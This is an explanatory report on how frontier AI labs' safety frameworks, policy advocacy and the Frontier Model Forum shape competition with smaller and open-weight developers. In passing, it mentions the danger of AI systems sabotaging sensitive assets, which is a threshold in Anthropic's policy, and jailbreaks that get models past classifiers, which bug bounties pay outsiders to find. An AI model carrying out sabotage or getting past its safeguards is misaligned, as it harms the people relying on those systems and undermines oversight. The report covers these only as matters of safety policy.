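# How frontier AI labs' safety programmes and policy advocacy affect competition among AI developers

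## How safety rules and programmes can change competition

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell access to those models and lobby governments over AI laws. They also run safety programmes, in which they test models for dangerous abilities, publish policies on what they will do if they find any, pay for shared research and hold some models back from general release. The labs and their supporters say this safety and policy work raises standards across the industry. Critics say it burdens smaller companies or shuts them out, and some say it is intended to. Economists have studied similar disputes over drug approval, banking rules and pollution limits for more than fifty years.

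### The developers

Smaller closed developers train their own models and sell access to them, as frontier labs do, but with far less money and computing power. Inflection AI was one until March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes this as a possible takeover in disguise. Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The Chinese company DeepSeek does this, as Meta did with its Llama models. Downstream developers adapt another company's model or build products on it. For example, a hospital group might train GPT-4 further on its own treatment records.

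A company can belong to more than one group. Google builds products on its own models, and Meta gave Llama away while reportedly buying hundreds of thousands of chips. The groups still matter because the same rule can be easy for one to follow and impossible for another. A company that runs its model on its own or rented servers sees every request and can watch for misuse, but an open-weight developer cannot see or recall the copies on other people's machines.

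### How concentrated the frontier is

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms at the frontier, where systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Much of that money buys computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

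OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five largest labs together account for less than half of the world's supply, and OpenAI and Anthropic for 15 to 20%. But those two labs' computing power has been growing faster than the world total. If they started from a 20% share and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would account for about 80% within five years.

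Customers have more choice than those figures suggest, but how much more depends on the measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American antitrust agencies now treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the usage of frontier models near 1,150 and finds the severe concentration further up the supply chain, where advanced chip packaging scores 8,100. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for running language models, reports a score of 2,086 in early 2026, down from 4,558 three years before, with the four largest firms still holding 81%. The study classes this market as moderately concentrated, but it is highly concentrated by the agencies' threshold.

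*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the standard account of why so few firms reach the frontier. Training a model costs far more than serving one more customer, so average cost falls as sales grow, and a newcomer has to start big to compete. One estimate cited in the paper puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Most of the engineers who can build such models already work for the leading firms, so a newcomer has to outbid those firms to hire them. Large technology companies also control most of the data that people generate online.

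All of these obstacles are lower for models behind the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that smaller models, open-weight releases and rented cloud capacity reduce some entry barriers. Companies with enough money can also reach the frontier. Musk's xAI, since absorbed into SpaceX, had a model in the top three of a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. By September 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies whose models beat the original GPT-4.

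### How a safety measure can hinder smaller developers

The simplest way safety rules and programmes can change competition is by adding fixed costs. A company has to write a safety policy, hire people to test models and keep records however many customers it has, so Vipra and Korinek expect large companies to bear these costs more easily. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), a discussion of work by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two American examples. The Food and Drug Administration requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, which established firms can afford far better than small innovators. Many smaller banks closed or sold out after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 raised the cost of compliance. Neither example shows that the rules were a mistake, because a rule can make people safer even if it also makes an industry more concentrated.

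Approval delays cost money too, even if the approval itself is free. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, cites a finding that federal reviews, including the delay they caused, made natural gas sold between states 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within one state. AI products become outdated much faster than gas contracts. When Korinek and Vipra listed the top models of five leading labs in September 2024, every one had been released or updated within the previous three months, so a three-month review would have lasted a whole product cycle. A start-up with only one product would have nothing to sell during the review, while a frontier lab could keep selling its previous model.

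Unequal access can also give some companies an advantage. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let a few partners, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, build on the model ahead of their competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally invested in Stripe. Vipra and Korinek thought competition authorities should scrutinise this. A lab that gives a model only to selected users because it judges general release too dangerous gives those users the same kind of head start. Access to officials can be just as unequal, since a company with policy staff can explain its testing methods to a regulator while the rules are still in draft, which a ten-person company usually cannot do.

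Rules drafted in that way may end up requiring what large firms already do. A performance standard sets a result and lets developers choose the method, while a specification standard prescribes the method and so costs least for developers that already use it. If a law required every developer to keep an internal team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses, or to monitor all use of its model, the frontier labs would have to change little. A small developer would have to build the team, and an open-weight developer could not comply with the monitoring duty at all.

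### How it can help them

Safety work also produces test software and published research that smaller developers can use for free. OpenAI released its evaluation platform as open-source software, which also brought it free testing of its own models. How much a smaller developer gains depends on whether it has the staff and computing power to run the tests, and whether the published methods suit its models.

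Small AI developers often lack customers' trust, which is hard to copy from a competitor. A bank that cannot judge a model may buy from a famous lab because it recognises the name. If an outside body tests models against a common standard, a lesser-known developer can show the bank its test results rather than rely on its reputation. This does not help the developer if the test costs more than the contract is worth.

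Lawmakers can also write duties that fall only on the largest firms. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, originally used a compute threshold, which covered models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper the threshold would catch companies far from the frontier, and a later amendment exempted models that cost less than $100 million in computing power to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill could also have missed capable models. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have escaped the bill. They would apply the duties to companies instead, based for instance on yearly spending on AI research or computing power. This would protect competition by exempting small firms however capable their models, but the law would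 not cover a small firm's model that turned out to be dangerous.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs every developer the same $2 million a year for testing, records and outside audits. Then suppose lawmakers exempt companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
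|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm would bear a cost 500 times as large, relative to its revenue, as the largest firm would. The exemption removes that burden, but a firm that reaches $500 million in revenue becomes liable for the full $2 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it must grow to about $510 million before it is as well off as it was just under the threshold. This hardly matters to a company that doubles its sales every year, but it gives a slow-growing company a reason to stay below the threshold or split in two. The newly covered firm also pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion firm does, so the exemption shifts the disadvantage to mid-sized challengers rather than ending it.

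In practice, a frontier lab would probably pay more than $2 million, since it has more models to test and more users to monitor. That would narrow the gap between the shares, but the gap would close only if the cost rose in proportion to revenue.

### Three theories of who gains from a rule

The idea that firms might welcome regulation comes mainly from the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". An industry can seek four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler expected industries with political power to prefer entry control to cash, because new firms would soon enter and share the cash. He noted that the American aviation regulator had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

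Stigler's main statistical test concerned the weight limits that states put on lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Limits were looser where railway journeys were long, because lorries threatened the railways less there. They were also looser where farmers owned many lorries and where the roads were good. The last result could reflect a public interest in preventing road damage as easily as lobbying, so even Stigler's own example mixes private and public reasons. He also did not think that big firms always win, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received 11.4% of their daily oil needs and the largest 3.8%. People now associate the term "regulatory capture" with his article, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler,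 "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it there.

Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, wanted to know why some companies feared losing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he drew his answer from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups, with Baptists supplying the public argument and bootleggers supplying money and political effort. Bootleggers also care about the details of a law. They would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking because they would lose their customers.

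One of his later cases shows how a firm can profit from a rule that restricts its own business. To protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser limited logging on 320,000 acres of its land in the early 1990s. Protecting the owl also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Timber prices soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81% in a year.

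Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when such a bargain pays. Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. The dominant firm sells to whatever demand the rivals leave unserved, its residual demand. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they supply less at any given price, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. The rule pays if, at the firm's original output, this price increase exceeds the increase in its own average cost. When the rule leaves customers' demand unchanged, the condition is:

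ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). The dominant firm's market share is σ, and the elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. If σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, the right-hand side is half of ΔMC. A rule that adds $1 to the rivals' marginal cost is then profitable for the dominant firm if it adds less than 50 cents to that firm's average cost. The dominant firm gains immediately, even if its rivals stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

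The model fits AI imperfectly. *Raising rivals fixed costs* summarises it as a model of variable costs, whereas the cost of a safety policy or an audit is mostly fixed. A fixed cost does not raise the cost of producing another unit. It harms competition by driving firms out or keeping them from entering, which Salop and Scheffman allow for when average costs rise far enough. Several large frontier labs also undercut one another, so if one lobbied a small rival out of business, the rival's customers might go to another lab. Customers may also value a safer product enough to be better off at a higher price.

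### Motive and effect

These theories can all hold even when a lab's founders sincerely fear what their models could do, because the rule they propose may still burden their competitors more than it burdens them. Vipra and Korinek say that established firms would find it easier to comply with proposals from OpenAI's researchers, including limits on the use of large amounts of computing power, "no matter what the intentions are". Companies sometimes state both commercial and safety motives. OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" and "safety concerns" as its reasons for withholding the size and design of GPT-4.

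To show that a rule changed competition, researchers need to compare firms it affected with firms it didn't, looking at entry and exit, compliance spending, prices and market shares. Economists have made such comparisons for Europe's privacy law. To show a company's motive, researchers need internal documents or a record of the amendments it sought and opposed. Studies of AI lobbying collect this kind of material. Profit alone proves little about motive, since a company can gain from a rule it never asked for. Market shares are also weak evidence of motive, because a failed attempt to exclude rivals does not change them.

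Yandle treats stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing producers and prescribed technologies as signs that a private interest influenced a rule. These signs are weaker evidence for AI than they were for power stations. A rule that is stricter for new models favours companies with models already on sale, but the newest models are also the most capable, so a regulator with no interest in protecting any company might write the same rule.

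### When competition itself is the danger

The case against burdening smaller developers depends on more competition being better, which many people who work on AI safety doubt. A company that fears losing its lead may cut safety research, shorten its tests and release a model early, and its competitors then have to follow. Vipra and Korinek write that if competition became this reckless, a monopoly held by one responsible developer would be preferable, because society would have time to understand the technology and regulate it. Governments would also find a few developers easier to watch than many.

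They object that nobody can count on the monopolist to act responsibly. The leading labs said they would put safety first, but they needed profits and had large technology companies as investors. Concentration also creates safety risks. Monopoly profits could pay for more powerful models sooner, a fault in one widely used model could spread through the whole economy, and a rich, concentrated industry would be better placed to capture its regulators. Cooperation on safety also has both benefits and risks. Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to tell labs which safety agreements were lawful, and warned that labs evaluating each other's models might agree to be lenient.

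When the two economists wrote in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. A year later they described "fierce competition" among the leading labs, with prices that barely covered running costs, and treated concentration as a future risk. OpenAI had responded to losing first place in a public ranking with a new release within a week. Such speed benefits customers, but the pressure to release quickly worries safety researchers.

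To address both dangers, Vipra and Korinek proposed in 2023 that antitrust authorities keep the market open to new entrants while regulators hold the makers of the most capable models to high safety standards, possibly through licences, much as they regulate public utilities. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, so they saw a smaller role for competition policy there, but still some role for regulation. The safety standards would make it harder to keep the frontier open to new entrants, because a new company would have to pay for its training run and meet the full standard before it had frontier revenue to cover either.

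## Company safety frameworks and the "race to the top"

Frontier labs wrote safety frameworks, their policies on dangerous AI abilities, before any law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and most of its large competitors now have one. Anthropic's leaders see this as a "race to the top", in which a leading company's safety practices push competitors to match them. If they are right, competition can raise safety standards, and governments have less need for rules that burden small companies.

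### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect in July. It covers four dangerous abilities. For each one, Anthropic sets a threshold, lists what it plans to do, and recommends what all frontier developers should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
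|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded groups, including any that steal the model |
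| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the models' behaviour and how the company monitors it | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, or speeding it up dramatically | Log and analyse all critical development work, and publish findings with outside review | Show safety even against leading states and the company's own executives |

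For the first ability, Anthropic starts with quick tests of a model's biological knowledge. Its models now pass most of these tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such trials end.

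Anthropic therefore acted as if its models might have crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it switched on a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous material, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff set out the evidence in a Risk Report, which the company publishes with some redactions. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The two inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers can publish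 criticism but cannot block a release.

The threshold for automated research is harder to apply, because it can depend on the pace of progress across many models. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly caused much of the change, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose a lab normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

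In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but called it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

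On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop development. Outsiders cannot fully check the forecast because Anthropic redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions may slow a dangerous race, but they also protect Anthropic's lead and keep the information from smaller developers.

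### Amodei's case for a race to the top

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the competitive argument for such practices in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), focusing mainly on recruitment. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice (X). When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates have done this. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them.

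The recruitment argument is plausible because few engineers can build frontier models. A lab that loses them because it lacks a safety practice has a commercial reason to adopt that practice, whatever its leaders believe about the risks. Smaller developers face the same pressure with less money. If the practice requires an expensive testing team, they may be unable to afford one, which would make hiring even harder.

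Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the approach, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

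That record is hard to assess from outside. The "race to the top" argument gives Anthropic a safety reason to build the best model and win the most customers, but an ordinary profit-seeking company would try to do the same. Its commercial success is therefore consistent with either motive. Whether the strategy makes AI safer overall depends on whether competitors copy Anthropic's safeguards faster than they speed up their own research in response to its models, and Amodei measures neither.

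### Who adopted frameworks, and when

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026, it named the spread of frameworks as one of the policy's successes, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework eight months after Anthropic's policy, in May 2024.

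A few days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), 12 companies published frameworks in 2025, though implementation was mixed.

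This order of events fits Anthropic's account, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's policy caused the others, because governments were pressing the same companies at the same time. In autumn 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. Meta acted 17 months after Anthropic and just before a deadline agreed with governments, so the deadline is the more likely cause in its case. Anthropic may still have influenced the others indirectly by giving officials a model of what to ask for.

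It would be better evidence if companies copied details that no government had requested. Anthropic says that some companies have introduced bioweapon classifiers similar to its own. This is closer to that kind of evidence, but companies facing the same danger could have developed the same solution independently. Amodei's account of recruitment could also be tested in principle, by checking competitors' internal records for policy changes that followed from rejected job offers. He does not name the companies or the practices, so for now the only support for the account is his word.

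### What independent graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an index in which a panel of experts grades the companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, hopes the grades will drive a race to the top. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few of the grades given to eight companies that December were above a C.

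A year after the first of these editions, the leading companies' overall grades had barely changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed, though xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

The best grade for safety frameworks rose from a C in summer 2025 to a B- in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but two of the nine companies still received an F. In the same edition, no company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening human survival. A strong race to the top should also have pulled up the weakest companies, but so far that has not happened.

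These grades compare companies' policies and practices with what the panel thinks they should do, so they don't show whether a company follows its own framework. Some of the evidence on that comes from the companies themselves. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the required interval between tests from three months to six. It now commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether the results were safe.

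### When competition lowers standards

Companies have also written terms into their frameworks that let them relax their own requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

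Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the new version "isn't much of a commitment". The four conditions limit how far OpenAI can go, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. A careless competitor could therefore lead a more careful one to loosen its safeguards, which is the opposite of what Amodei describes.

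*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. The 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, dropped that general promise. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

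Anthropic gave three other reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking competitors and governments to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels in a way that made them easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

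Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors:

- If it is clearly ahead in building a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

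Anthropic also promises to try seriously to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar cost. This makes the race to the top company policy, although Anthropic does not promise to delay a model in order to match a safeguard. Its two promises to delay do not apply when it is level with a competitor that takes few precautions, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then.

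Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. He pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to Axios, however, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, and described this as "moving the goalposts".

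The record so far suggests that competitors copy safety measures when doing so places little burden on them. A framework takes little effort to write, and Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. But a lab that paused development could lose its place at the frontier, and the leading labs have moved away from promising to pause.

### What frameworks mean for smaller developers

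Frameworks extend beyond the largest companies. The Seoul signatories included Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea, which have far less computing power than the frontier labs. But the testing a framework requires costs much more than writing the document. Anthropic's policy gives no budget for this testing, although the tasks it lists give some idea of the scale.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages just on the danger of sabotage by AI systems. The company's bug bounty has had hundreds of participants. In its October *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated system to search for the kinds of weakness the bounty targets, and had compared the system with the results of nearly five months of bounties. Anthropic's policy requires it to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, more than many small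 developers have. Even Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time for thorough work.

Most of these costs are fixed, so they burden small developers most. Classifiers are a partial exception, because developing them is a fixed cost but running them on each request costs more as use grows. They also do little for open-weight developers, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

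A small developer can avoid much of the expense if its models are plainly weaker than models others have already tested. Anthropic recommends that whoever decides which developers must prove their models safe try "to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden".

Downstream developers receive the lab's safeguards as part of the product and do not have to build their own, but they also have to accept the lab's decisions about who may use the model and for what. A classifier may block a biotechnology start-up's legitimate questions about viruses, for example. Anthropic allows exemptions for trusted users, and in 2024 it planned to judge applicants by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. A large drug company with its own compliance department would probably pass this vetting more easily than a start-up.

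Safety frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary for the largest developers. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish them, and OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

There is less evidence that customers demand frameworks, and Amodei claims only that customers "sometimes" add to the pressure. Buyers can now compare models on safety in other ways, such as with an index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December. The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including when users try common tricks, while still answering harmless ones. It does not grade frameworks, so a small developer could score well without a large policy staff.

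### Should policy rely on self-governance?

Some critics think governments should pay much less attention to company frameworks. They argue that frontier models are so expensive that labs depend on investors and cloud companies for billions of dollars, and these backers can take their money and chips elsewhere. A lab that kept holding back profitable models would lose the funding it needs to stay at the frontier. On this view, even sincere leaders end up maximising profit and abandon a framework once it becomes expensive to follow.

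The critics point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. They also note that Meta competed without a framework until 2025 and suffered no obvious loss of business. They oppose writing the frameworks into law, because companies would have set the starting point and could favour duties that suit their own methods or hold back smaller competitors. They would prefer legislators to draft rules from scratch and treat the labs' policy teams as lobbyists.

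Anthropic regards this influence on legislation as a success. It says its policy and others like it helped inform the laws in California and New York and the European code, and that it had set out to encourage such transparency. Amodei argues that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September, he writes that Anthropic has kept advocating regulation even when accused of regulatory capture. He has also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees before any law requires it.

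The two sides are fairly close on enforcement. Anthropic now writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough. The critics' prediction fits the 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for no longer promising to pause alone. The prediction fits less well with the weapons safeguards, which Anthropic has kept and improved since May 2025, although they cost money to run and no competitor's behaviour forced it to adopt them.

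## The Frontier Model Forum and free safety-testing tools

Frontier labs that test for the same dangers have reason to share some of the work. Since 2023 they have done so through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that its member companies fund and oversee. Any developer can read the Forum's guidance, but only members receive its information about new threats and weaknesses. Smaller developers can also get free testing software from governments, non-profits and some of the labs themselves.

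### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023. In a joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to identify best practices, support safety research and share information with one another and with governments. They also planned "a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks". Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were also among the five companies that owned most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

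According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must:

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them;
- show that it reviews its models' safety throughout their life, and that a review can delay or suspend a release;
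- support safety research, including third-party evaluations;
- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

The third condition does not require a promise to pause development, so a member can drop such a promise and still qualify.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum at first defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this would have excluded a company that only matched the leaders. The Forum's *Our mission* page now gives a wider definition, which includes any model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on common benchmarks or on tests of dangerous abilities. A company releasing a model in December 2026 would have to beat the best models widely deployed by December 2025, but not those released since. The Forum chose this definition to let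 in more companies that could contribute.

The fees are small by industry standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If six members shared that equally, each would pay $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the three-year minimum. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue would pay 2.5% of it each year. But a company of that size could hardly afford to train a frontier model, so the capability requirement excludes far more developers than the fee does. The requirement also excludes most downstream developers, whose products may depend entirely on members' models.

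Some large companies are also outside the Forum. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026, alongside four Forum members. Neither company had been a Forum member in June. Their signing shows that a company with enough money can reach the government without joining the Forum. They may never have applied to join, so their absence is not evidence that the Forum turned away a competitor.

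### What the Forum publishes

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The first briefs explain basic terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Later ones cover the parts of a safety framework, security for AI agents, and when a model's knowledge of biology calls for stronger safeguards. The technical reports explain how to put a framework into practice, from testing for dangerous abilities to hiring outside assessors.

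Some of the Forum's definitions could affect what companies have to do. In a brief from May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished three activities that people often confuse:

- Information sharing is the exchange of warnings about threats and weaknesses.
- Incident reporting means telling an authority about an incident after it has happened, within a set time.
- Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

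The Forum warned that confusing weaknesses with incidents could produce rules "too broad to be actionable or too narrow to enable meaningful oversight". The distinction also matters to small developers. If a law made companies report every weakness they found, rather than only actual incidents, a ten-person company might spend much of its time on reports.

The publications can save a smaller developer from having to work out from scratch what a framework should contain, but the developer still needs staff, computing power and secure facilities to carry one out. The Forum also argues against publishing everything. Its March 2025 scheme for biological tests sorts results into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. There is a good safety reason for this, because detailed results could help someone trying to build a weapon. But a small developer without contacts among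 those experts would see only the public results.

| Output | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Issue briefs and technical reports | Anyone |
| A virology test paid for by the AI Safety Fund | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers |
| A test on bacterial weapons paid for by the fund | Nobody outside yet, as of December 2025, pending a security review |
| Collections of jailbreaks and warnings about attackers | Member companies |

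### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The second is threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a lab's systems. The third is evidence that a model has gained a dangerous ability, for example in hacking or weapons design. The agreement restricted the exchange to member companies, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea by alerting researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

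A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also built test datasets for biology and hacking questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The update gave no count of the exchanges and no example of a weakness that a member had fixed as a result. The Future of Life Institute had found in 2025 that details of the agreement's use were unclear, and Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) made the same complaint. Members probably benefit, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

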